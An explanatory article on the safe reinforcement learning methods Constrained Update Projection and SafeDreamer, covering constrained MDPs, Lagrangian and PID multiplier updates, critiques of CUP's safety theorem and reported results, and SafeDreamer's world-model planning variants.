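# SafeDreamer and Constrained Update Projection: safe reinforcement learning methods co-authored by Yaodong Yang

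## Reward, cost and the constrained learning problem

Constrained Update Projection (CUP) and SafeDreamer are safe reinforcement learning methods. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to collect as much reward as it can by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also counts unsafe events in a separate signal, the cost, and tries to keep the total cost under a limit. CUP corrects every update to the agent's policy (the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state) so that the update respects the limit. SafeDreamer plans and trains inside a learned model of the environment. Long Yang and Jiaming Ji led the work on CUP. Gang Pan of Zhejiang University is its corresponding author, and Yaodong Yang of Peking University is the seventh of its eight authors. Weidong Huang, Jiaming Ji and Chunhe Xia led the work on SafeDreamer,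 and Yaodong Yang is its corresponding author.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites CUP as "Yang et al. (2022)", which refers to Long Yang, not Yaodong Yang. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also lists in its references an earlier CUP preprint whose six authors do not include Yaodong Yang. His part in CUP was therefore probably smaller than in SafeDreamer, though author lists are weak evidence of who did what.

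### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

Both papers pose the same formal problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward at each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit b. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

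where J_R is the expected return, meaning the total reward over an episode, and J_C is the expected total cost:

J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The general definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, but the CUP and SafeDreamer papers both use only one.

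The limit applies to the average cost per episode. A policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25 exactly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention stricter forms, such as a cap on the probability of a high total cost or on the average cost of the worst episodes, but the plain average is the usual choice.

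Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event may not prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated safety tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

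The right penalty weight is hard to choose in advance. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred very large costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues add that even a penalty that yields a safe policy by the end of training may permit a lot of unsafe behaviour before then. They also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain. A limit on cost captures this saturation point, unlike a weighted sum of reward and cost.

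A standing objection to this approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent, so the constraint only moves the difficulty from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards, and that a rule against hitting people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. The second claim is a conjecture that their experiments do not test. The objection matters little for the benchmarks discussed here, because the simulator itself counts the unsafe events.

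### The Lagrangian method

A common way to solve a CMDP turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose weight changes during training. This Lagrangian method works with the objective

J_R(π) − m(J_C(π) − b)

in which m, the multiplier, is never negative. Training changes the policy so as to raise this quantity and changes m so as to lower it. When the cost is above the limit the bracket is positive, so m goes up and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. When the cost is below the limit, m comes down again.

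Suppose there are only two policies and the cost limit is 25. Policy A has a return of 20 and a cost of 60, and policy B has a return of 12 and a cost of 20. The objective is 20 − 35m for A and 12 + 5m for B.

| Multiplier m | Objective for A | Objective for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 12.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 13 | 13 | tie |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | B |

A is the better policy until m reaches 0.2, after which B is better. The method's weakness is the time m takes to reach that value. The usual rule adds a small multiple of the excess cost to m after each round of training. If that multiple is 0.001 and m starts at zero, each round with policy A adds 0.035. The agent therefore spends six rounds at a cost of 60, more than twice the limit, before m passes 0.2 and it switches to B. Because B is under the limit, m then falls by 0.005 a round, and the agent returns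 to A after a few rounds. In the long run it uses A about once for every seven rounds of B, so the average cost is exactly the limit of 25, although no single round has that cost.

Real policies change gradually rather than jumping between two options, but the same lag appears. Achiam and colleagues observe that, in the method's usual form, the policy is sure to satisfy the constraint only at convergence. In their experiment with the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350. The cost then shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very large multiplier is a poor fix, because on simpler tasks a starting value of 1,000 kept the agent safe but could cut its return substantially. Ji and colleagues similarly report that the cost oscillates if the multiplier changes too fast, and that training is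 slow if it changes too slowly.

The method also works outside robotics. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, ICLR 2024), from Yaodong Yang's group, applies a Lagrangian constraint to language models. One learned model scores helpfulness as the reward, and another scores harm as the cost.

### PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO

Three older methods are the usual points of comparison. All are model-free, meaning they learn only from real interaction and do not also learn a model that predicts the environment. Evaluating a new policy properly would require running it, but these methods only have data from the old policy. They therefore estimate the new policy's return or cost with a surrogate function, which can be computed from the old data. The surrogate averages the advantages of the new policy's actions, where an advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the old policy's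 average behaviour in that state. The surrogate is reliable only while the two policies are close, so each method must limit the size of its updates.

TRPO-Lagrangian builds on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each policy update by capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps this cap and adds an adjustable cost penalty to the objective.

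PPO-Lagrangian does the same with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes less computation. PPO commonly removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value, so ordinary gradient steps are enough. Ji and colleagues set this fraction to 20 per cent.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead includes the cost limit in each update. The update maximizes the reward surrogate over policies whose cost surrogate is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch each time, so it avoids the lag described above.

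The exact CPO update requires too much computation for a neural network, so Achiam and colleagues solve an approximate one. They replace the reward and cost surrogates with linear (first-order Taylor) approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic (second-order) one. The solution involves the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the policy network. Inverting a matrix this large is impractical, so CPO estimates the products it needs with the iterative conjugate gradient method. A line search then shortens the step if it violates the surrogate constraint. If no permissible step exists, CPO takes one that only reduces cost.

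A theorem for CPO shows that after an exact update, without the Taylor approximations, the cost can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage in any state. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values that Ji and colleagues use, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε.

CPO has also done poorly in some experiments. Achiam and colleagues found in 2017 that it kept to the cost limit better than a Lagrangian method, but in 2019 Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the reverse on 18 harder tasks. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, the average cost above the limit was 0.593 for CPO, 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned more reward, 0.784 against 0.24 and 0.331, but largely by being less safe. Ray and colleagues attribute its poor result to approximation errors. They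 tuned all the methods by hand and left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that the 2017 experiments mostly used, so the two studies are not fully comparable.

These weaknesses motivated CUP. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) object that there is no theory of how far CPO's Taylor approximations differ from the functions they replace, and that every update requires a lot of computation because of the matrix inverse. CUP uses neither the approximations nor the inverse. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's surrogates and its cap on the KL divergence.

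### The tasks and the customary limit

Most of the tests that matter for comparing CUP and SafeDreamer come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, its 2023 successor from Yaodong Yang's group. In a typical task, a robot must cross a cluttered floor. The original robots are Point, which turns and moves in a plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and is much harder to control. In the Goal task the robot must reach a marked circle, in Push it must move a box into one, and in Button it must press the lit button. After each success the simulator picks a new target and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so a good policy succeeds many times in one episode.

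The robot incurs cost from the clutter around it. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not. Vases are fragile objects that it should not touch or move. Gremlins, which appear in the Button tasks, are moving objects that it has to avoid. Each task has three levels, with no unsafe elements at level 0 and progressively more at levels 1 and 2. The *Task Example* page of Safety-Gymnasium's official documentation defines Goal level 1 with eight hazards and one vase that the robot can hit without cost. Level 2 has more hazards, and hitting a vase does carry a cost. The simulator draws a new layout for every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

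The agent's input depends on the version of the task. In the vector version, it receives a list of numbers giving readings of its own motion and simulated lidar readings for each kind of object. The goal lidar in Safety-Gymnasium has 16 readings between 0 and 1. In the camera version, the agent receives images and has to work out where the hazards are. Researchers usually test CUP's family of methods on vectors, whereas SafeDreamer handles both vectors and images.

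An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In the standard Safety Gym tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens in it and 0 otherwise. The software sets no cost limit, so the experimenter chooses one. Ray and colleagues chose 25 per episode, Ji and colleagues kept that value, and it has become customary. This limit allows an average of one unsafe step in forty, so an agent that "satisfies the constraint" may still drive through hazards fairly regularly.

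The figure of 25 is also an undiscounted sum, whereas the CMDP formulas discount future costs. A constant cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over an episode, but only to about 2.5 when discounted with γ = 0.99. A theorem about discounted cost therefore does not directly apply to the totals in a results table.

Safety-Gymnasium was first built to fix a maintenance problem in Safety Gym, which depended on mujoco-py, a link to the MuJoCo physics simulator that went without updates or support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation* describes the old library as widely used but unmaintained. Ji and colleagues connected the tasks to MuJoCo directly and doubled the speed of image rendering on ordinary processors. They added two robots (Ant and Racecar), more realistic camera scenes, tasks for several agents at once, and SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that includes CUP. They also changed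 the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from shaking, so scores from the two suites are not strictly interchangeable, even on tasks with the same names.

Four of SafeDreamer's five authors and at least three of CUP's eight also co-authored the new benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium.

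## Constrained Update Projection: improve the policy, then correct it

CUP splits every policy update into two steps. The first step raises the reward without accounting for the cost, so it can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. The second step replaces that policy with the closest one that stays within the limit.

### The two steps

Call the current policy π_k. Using the data that π_k has gathered, the improvement step finds the policy π′ that maximises

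E[ (π(a|s) / π_k(a|s)) · A_R(s, a) ] − α √KL(π_k, π)

A_R(s, a) is the reward advantage of action a in state s. The ratio in front of it corrects for the data having come from π_k instead of the new policy π. The last term penalizes moving away from π_k, and α sets the strength of the penalty. CPO uses a hard cap on the KL divergence instead of this penalty.

The projection step then finds π_{k+1}, the policy closest to π′ that satisfies

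J_C(π_k) + h · E[A_C(s, a)] + β √KL(π_k, π) ≤ b

The left-hand side is the cost surrogate. It starts from the cost of the current policy and adds the average cost advantage A_C of the new policy's actions. The factor h, explained below, turns this average into a total. The β term adds a safety margin that grows with the distance from π_k, because data from π_k are less reliable for policies further from it. Yang and colleagues measure closeness to π′ by KL divergence as well.

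Suppose a robot faces the same choice 100 times in an episode, the risky option has a cost of 1 each time, and the cost limit is 25. The current policy takes the risky option 20 per cent of the time, for a cost of 20. The improvement step raises this to 40 per cent, for a cost of 40. If β is 0, the projection step brings it back to 25 per cent, which meets the limit exactly. If β is 20, the result is about 23.7 per cent, because the margin accounts for the remaining 1.3 units of cost.

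### Bounds for generalized advantage estimation

Yang and colleagues claim three advances over earlier methods: performance bounds that cover generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a single theory that includes CPO's bound as a special case, and an implementation that needs only ordinary gradient steps.

GAE relies on a critic V, a network that predicts future return from a state. After each step, the critic's prediction turns out to be wrong by

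e_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and GAE estimates the advantage as a fading sum of these errors:

e_t + γλ e_{t+1} + (γλ)² e_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error, so it has little noise but is biased by any mistakes in the critic. With λ = 1, the rest of the episode counts in full, which removes that bias but adds noise. The CUP experiments use λ = 0.95 for both reward and cost. The factor h in the projection step is (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, h is 100 for λ = 0 and 5.95 for λ = 0.95.

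Other researchers had already combined GAE with CPO's approach, but without a theory for it. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the new policy's return and an upper bound on its cost, both in terms of GAE advantages. Each bound has a surrogate and an error term that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. When λ goes to 0, the return bound becomes the one Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO.

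The third claim is about computation. CUP follows the gradient of the surrogates themselves in small batches, as PPO does, whereas CPO solves an approximate problem. But the theory is about exact solutions to the improvement and correction steps, which a limited number of gradient steps on a neural network will not find.

### PCPO and FOCOPS

Two methods from 2020 are similar to CUP. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), by Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues, already used the same two steps of improving the reward and then projecting back onto the set of policies that satisfy the cost surrogate. As Yang and colleagues describe it, PCPO caps the KL divergence in the improvement step and has no β term in the projection. It also keeps CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, which require a matrix inverse. CUP's novelty relative to PCPO is therefore its GAE surrogates and gradient-based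 implementation.

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, deals with the cost at the start. It first solves CPO's problem as if the policy could be any probability distribution at all. The solution has a simple form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp( (A_R(s, a) − m·A_C(s, a)) / T )

Here m is the multiplier on cost and T is a temperature that controls how far the policy moves. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and those with a high cost advantage less likely. FOCOPS then trains the policy network to imitate π*. This step is also a projection, but onto the policies that the network can represent, while CUP projects onto those that meet the limit. FOCOPS avoided convex approximations and matrix inversion before CUP did.

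### The safety guarantee

Theorem 2 of the CUP paper limits how far the cost can exceed b after one update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + h·ι·β·ε·√(2χ)

In this formula χ is the average KL divergence between π_k and π′, and ε is the largest average size of the one-step cost error in any state. The constant ι is

ι = γ(1 − λ)(γλ(n − 1) + 1) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γλ))

where n is the number of states. A matching formula, with α in place of β, limits the loss of return.

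With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, ι doesn't depend on the number of states and equals 99. If β is 1 and χ is 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε, the same as in CPO's theorem. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 states, ι is about 78,000 and the permitted excess is about 66,000 times ε. The robots in the experiments have real-valued states, so n is infinite. At the λ CUP uses, this makes the bound infinite too, so the theorem doesn't limit the excess on these tasks.

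The dependence on β is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues remark that if α and β both shrink to zero during training, Theorem 2 implies steady improvement and, in the long run, safety. But β is the size of the safety margin, and removing a safety margin should not make a policy safer. The underlying cost bound, Proposition 2 in the paper, contains no β. Combined with the constraint in the projection step, it gives

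J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + (K − β) √KL(π_k, π_{k+1}), where K = √2·h·ι·ε

The possible excess is thus largest when β is 0 and disappears when β reaches K. Theorem 2 wrongly states the reverse because its proof multiplies the error term of Proposition 2 by β without justification. An appendix to the same paper ties β to a constant much like K, which conflicts with letting β go to zero. Smaller updates would reduce the excess, but shrinking α would increase it, because α is the penalty that keeps updates small.

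Setting β equal to K would restore the guarantee but make policy updates impractically small. For λ = 0, K is about 14,000 times ε. If ε were 0.1 and the current policy's cost were 5 units below the limit, an update that left the average cost advantage at zero could have a KL divergence of at most 0.000013. Yang and colleagues report settings for CUP that include a bound of 0.02, more than a thousand times as large.

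Proposition 2 fails for some values of λ. When λ = 1, ι is zero, so the cost should never rise by more than the surrogate predicts. For example, a robot might start in room A. Its old policy always stays there, and would do no harm in room B if it ever went. The new policy usually goes to B and breaks things. The surrogate evaluates the move to B as if the old policy took over afterwards, so it predicts no extra cost, but the true cost rises. The bound also fails in this example when λ is just below 1. The mistake is in the proof of Theorem 1, which Proposition 2 relies on. Yang and colleagues correct for the new policy's different actions, but they replace the states it would later reach with those the old policy would reach. At λ = 0 this step doesn't involve later states, so the mistake doesn't affect the CPO case.

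The argument for how to carry out the projection also has a gap. Yang and colleagues turn the constrained problem into a penalised one with a multiplier. The two are equivalent if the problem is convex and some policy lies strictly within the limit. To show that such a policy always exists, they write that the cost surrogate is zero at the current policy. By their own definition it equals J_C(π_k), the current policy's cost, because the advantage and distance terms vanish there. The argument therefore works only if the current policy is already below the limit, but a correction is most needed when the policy exceeds it. In *CSPO*, a later method with a similar cost surrogate, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note that the surrogate at the current policy gives that policy's own violation, and they explicitly assume that a strictly safe policy exists.

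The proof of Theorem 2 also requires π_k to be within the limit, a condition missing from the theorem. The convexity holds only when policies are treated as probability distributions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the problem can be non-convex in the neural network weights that training adjusts.

### From the theory to the code

The algorithm that runs is simpler than the one in the theorems. In the paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, PPO's limit on changes in an action's probability, known as clipping, replaces the α penalty in the improvement step. The projection step becomes the minimisation of

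KL(π′, π) + m · h · E[ (π(a|s) / π_k(a|s)) · A_C(s, a) ]

The β term is gone. The multiplier m follows the ordinary Lagrangian rule,

m ← max(0, m + η(J_C − b))

where η is a step size, 0.01 in the experiments. Yang and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that the new policy stays close to the old one, so the expected cost advantage is roughly zero and they can leave it out.

This simplification delays the correction. In the earlier example, the current policy had a cost of 20 and the improvement step raised it to 40. An exact projection would have brought it back to 25 immediately. The practical rule uses the latest measured cost, which is 20 and below the limit, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays there. The second step then minimises only the KL term, which is already zero at π′, so the policy doesn't change. The robot gathers its next batch of data at a cost of 40, and m rises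 only after that, by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. In practice, CUP therefore has the same lag as other Lagrangian methods. It differs from PPO-Lagrangian in handling reward and cost in separate steps, with a KL term that keeps the second step close to the result of the first.

OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements CUP in this way. Its code updates the multiplier (which its comments call "the naive lagrange multiplier update"), runs a normal PPO update, and then minimises the KL divergence plus the weighted cost advantage. The code has no β either. It adds an optional early stopping rule, which ends the minimisation once the policy has moved too far from π′.

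Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to reduce the lag. Whenever the estimated cost is over the limit, CSPO immediately adds an extra amount to the multiplier. To avoid overshooting, this amount is smaller the more strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy.

It is not entirely clear which version of CUP produced the published results. The settings table in the CUP paper has no clipping coefficient for CUP. It does have a temperature of 1.5 and a KL bound of 0.02, neither of which appears in Algorithm 1. FOCOPS has the same two values.

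### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested CUP on simulated robots in MuJoCo and on Safety Gym, since Safety-Gymnasium did not yet exist. The MuJoCo results are averages over 10 training runs with different random seeds. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, and its speed is the cost. Humanoid-Circle is the circle task from the CPO experiments, here with a two-legged robot. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost.

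| Task (cost limit) | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,744 / 99.1 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,012 / 112.5 |
| Hopper (83) | 2,026 / 80.0 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 1,010 / 83.3 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 33.4 / 23.3 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 35.6 / 54.9 |
| Humanoid (20) | 1,067 / 19.9 | 543 / 20.0 | 322 / 22.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 769 / 48.2 | 713 / 47.7 | 243 / 41.2 |

These are strong results. CUP's average cost is within the limit on all five tasks, and its return is the highest on four of them, even when CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are included in the comparison. On the fifth, Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian and PCPO have higher returns, but their costs are more than twice the limit, and CUP is the only one of the six methods under it. CUP's lead is less certain on Humanoid-Circle, where its return is 56 higher than that of FOCOPS but varies by about 64 in either direction.

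The results on Safety Gym are more mixed. The cost limit was 25 on all four tasks, and training lasted 500 rounds of 5,000 steps.

| Task | CUP | CPO | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 23.7 / 24.7 | 21.3 / 39.0 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 19.2 / 28.2 |
| Point Button 1 | 19.5 / 26.7 | 17.7 / 69.6 | 8.4 / 18.6 | 4.7 / 30.4 | 5.4 / 25.2 |
| Car Goal 1 | 27.4 / 30.8 | 33.0 / 30.5 | 17.7 / 25.5 | 19.9 / 29.6 | 17.8 / 23.0 |
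| Car Button 1 | 12.1 / 29.4 | 5.8 / 93.9 | 9.5 / 19.6 | 0.4 / 16.2 | 0.5 / 23.2 |

CUP earns the highest return on three tasks, but its average cost exceeds the limit by 7 per cent on Point Button, 23 per cent on Car Goal and 18 per cent on Car Button. On Car Goal, CPO has a higher return and a slightly lower cost. FOCOPS stays within the limit on both Button tasks but has a lower return than CUP.

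The accompanying text is more favourable to CUP than the table is. Yang and colleagues write that CUP reaches a return of 21.27 on Point Button "within the safety region", but the table lists a return of 19.52 at a cost of 26.67. They also write that CPO's cost on Car Goal is higher than CUP's, but in the table it is slightly lower. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the caption to the learning curves gives 3 seeds and the caption to the table gives 10.

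Yang and colleagues also found that changing the clipping fraction between 0.05 and 0.3 made little difference to CUP's MuJoCo results. When they changed the cost limit on Swimmer from 10 to 30, CUP's cost followed it. They did not test CUP without its second step or with different values of λ, so the source of its advantage is hard to identify. The GAE theory probably doesn't explain it, because CPO, FOCOPS and both Lagrangian methods also used GAE with λ = 0.95. Part of the gap between CUP and PPO-Lagrangian may come from the caps on their multipliers, which were 2 for CUP and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian.

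## SafeDreamer: planning and training inside a learned world model

SafeDreamer is designed for cost limits close to zero, whereas the Safety Gym tests of CUP used a limit of 25. Huang and colleagues argue that when the limit is this low, Lagrangian methods either exceed it or stay within it without completing the task. They suggest the cause is error in the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost from a state. An error of one or two units matters much more when the limit is 2 than when it is 25. The robot can easily reach zero cost by staying where it starts, which is always a safe place, but earning reward as well is hard.

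An agent that can predict the results of its actions can reject dangerous ones without trying them. Before SafeDreamer, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) planned with a learned model in Safety Gym in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, and their agent broke the safety constraint far less often than model-free agents did. Their model predicted sensor readings, while SafeDreamer also works from camera images. Two of SafeDreamer's three variants also account for danger beyond the end of the plan.

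### What the world model learns

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that consists of a world model, a critic and an actor (the policy network). In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

The world model compresses each observation into a short code, z, and keeps a memory, h, of what came before. At each step it does the following:

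1. It updates h from the previous h, the previous code and the last action.
2. It predicts the new code z from h alone.
3. When the real observation arrives, an encoder computes the actual z.
4. From h and z together, it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the observation.

Training brings the predicted code closer to the actual one, as measured by KL divergence, and reduces the errors in step 4. Once the predictions in step 2 are good enough, the model can skip step 3 and feed its own predictions back in. It can then simulate a sequence of actions without new images. In Safety-Gymnasium, SafeDreamer's world model predicted 45 frames from the planned actions after receiving 25 real ones. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with examples but do not give an error rate.

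DreamerV3's actor and critic learn from these imagined sequences, which are 16 steps long. The critic estimates the reward that would come after the sequence ends. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor and does no search.

DreamerV3 has no separate cost signal, so SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor, which estimates the cost of each state, and a cost critic, which estimates the total future cost. Both are hard to train because most steps have no cost. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can be highly accurate overall while labelling every state safe. SafeDreamer's critics output probabilities over a range of possible totals on a compressed scale, instead of a single number, a technique from DreamerV3 that helps with rare, large values.

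The three variants use these parts differently:

| Variant | How it chooses an action | 15-step cost test | Cost critic affects choices | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Search before every action | Yes | No | None |
| OSRP-Lag | Search before every action | Yes | Yes | PID |
| BSRP-Lag | Trained actor, no search | No | Yes | Augmented Lagrangian |

### OSRP: searching for a safe plan

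OSRP stands for online safety-reward planning. Before every action, it searches for a good plan inside the world model:

1. Start with a normal distribution over sequences of 15 actions.
2. Sample 500 sequences from it.
3. Predict the reward and cost of each sequence with the world model.
4. Keep the sequences whose predicted cost is under the limit.
5. Select those with the highest predicted return, and set the mean and standard deviation of the distribution to match them.
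6. Go back to step 2, until there have been six rounds.
7. Sample a sequence from the final distribution and execute its first action.

The robot then receives a new observation and the search starts again. Each decision requires 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 predicted steps. The predicted return includes the reward critic's estimate of the reward after the 15 steps, so a plan that ends near the goal can score well without reaching it. On vector tasks, but not vision tasks, an actor trained only on reward generates 25 more sequences in each round to speed up the search.

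The test in step 4 scales the predicted cost up to a full episode of 1,000 steps:

(predicted cost / 15) × 1,000 < 2

One predicted unit of cost gives a score of about 67, far above the limit of 2. To pass, a plan must have a total predicted cost below 0.03, or 0.002 per step, so the model must predict that the plan is almost free of hazards. This calculation ignores that the robot repeats each action for four simulator steps. If an episode counts as 250 decisions instead of 1,000 steps, one unit gives a score of about 17, which still fails.

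The test is stricter than the constraint in a CMDP. A limit of 2 permits an average of two unsafe steps per episode, but OSRP does not track the cost the robot has already incurred. It rejects a plan that is certain to incur one unit of cost, even if the episode has been safe so far.

Suppose the search samples only five plans, needs at least two safe ones, and refits the distribution to the best two:

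| Plan | Predicted return | Predicted cost | Scaled cost | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a hazard | 9 | 1.2 | 80 | No |
| Along the edge of the hazard | 8 | 0.06 | 4 | No |
| Short detour | 7 | 0.015 | 1 | Yes |
| Long detour | 4 | 0.006 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Standing still | 0 | 0.003 | 0.2 | Yes |

OSRP selects the two detours, and the next round samples plans similar to them. If OSRP needed four safe plans, this round would have too few, so it would rank all five plans by predicted cost, ignoring the return, and select the long detour and standing still. Later rounds would probably contain more safe plans, and OSRP would then consider the return again.

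Plain OSRP has no Lagrangian multiplier. It controls cost only through the test and this fallback.

The search procedure is the constrained cross-entropy method. The ordinary cross-entropy method repeatedly samples candidates and refits the sampling distribution to the best ones. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a limit on the expected cost. In their simulations, the method found policies within the limit even when the initial policy exceeded it. Wen and Topcu used the method mainly to search for policy parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues used a version of it to search for action sequences, as SafeDreamer does.

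As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues also trained several networks to predict the robot's movements and judged each plan by the highest cost that resulted from any of their predictions. If one network predicts a collision and the others do not, the plan counts as unsafe. SafeDreamer has a single world model, so it cannot detect such disagreement.

### OSRP-Lag: danger beyond the plan

A plan can pass OSRP's test and still lead to trouble. If it ends with the robot moving quickly towards a hazard that is 16 steps away, the predicted cost over the first 15 steps is zero. OSRP-Lag therefore ranks the plans that pass the test by

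predicted return − m × long-term cost

where m is the multiplier. The estimate of long-term cost, C, combines the cost predictor with the cost critic V_C. It starts from the critic's estimate at the last step of the plan and works backwards:

C_t = c_t + γ[(1 − λ)V_C(s_{t+1}) + λC_{t+1}]

As in GAE, λ sets the balance between the critic and the step-by-step predictions. Here it is 0.95, and γ is 0.997.

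In the planning variants, the critics learn from imagined sequences in which the reward-driven actor chooses the actions. The cost critic therefore estimates the future cost if this actor, which ignores cost, took over at the end of the plan. This probably overstates the danger, since the planner stays in control. This overestimate may help explain why Huang and colleagues found OSRP-Lag more cautious than OSRP on the more cluttered Goal level 2.

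OSRP-Lag adjusts m with a PID rule, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard method in control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual multiplier update is purely integral: m depends on the sum of past excesses over the limit, which is why it lags and the cost oscillates. Their rule is

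m = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The first term responds immediately to the current excess. The second is the ordinary Lagrangian update, with the sum kept at or above zero. The third raises m when the cost is increasing, even if it is under the limit, and ignores decreases. On Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the oscillations and that the derivative term could prevent overshoot. The benefit may not be general, because experiments in *Saute RL* (2022) showed no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning.

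SafeDreamer updates m from the real cost of each episode, using K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01, and caps m at 0.1. If the limit is 2, an episode with a cost of 3 brings m to the cap through the proportional term alone. Because of the cap, one unit of long-term cost never outweighs more than 0.1 units of return, so the 15-step test remains the main protection.

The PID algorithm printed in the SafeDreamer paper differs in one line from the original by Stooke and colleagues. Its running sum adds the latest rise in cost instead of the excess over the limit. A rise is never negative, so the sum could never fall, and m would eventually stay at its cap even when the cost was zero. This is probably a misprint, because Huang and colleagues write that the two updates are the same.

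### BSRP-Lag: training a safe actor

Searching before every action is too slow for some uses, so BSRP-Lag (BSRP stands for background safety-reward planning) trains an actor to be safe in advance. The world model starts from past observations and generates imagined sequences of 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. Training then adjusts the actor to increase predicted return and reduce predicted cost. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly, without the 45,000 predicted steps. No final check rejects dangerous actions, so safety depends entirely on what the actor has learned.

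BSRP-Lag uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual linear one. Let Δ be the predicted cost minus the limit, and let μ be the strength of the squared penalty. As long as m + μΔ is not negative, the penalty is

mΔ + (μ/2)Δ²

and the new multiplier is m + μΔ. Otherwise the penalty no longer depends on the cost, and m becomes zero.

For example, suppose m is at its starting value of 0.01 and μ = 1. If the predicted cost is 3 above the limit, the linear part of the penalty is only 0.03, but the squared part is 4.5, so the actor has a strong incentive to reduce cost even before m has had time to grow. If the predicted cost is 2 below the limit, the penalty has no effect on the actor. Stooke and colleagues note that a squared penalty damps oscillations in much the same way as their proportional term. In SafeDreamer, μ is at least 1 from the first update and can only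 increase, though very slowly.

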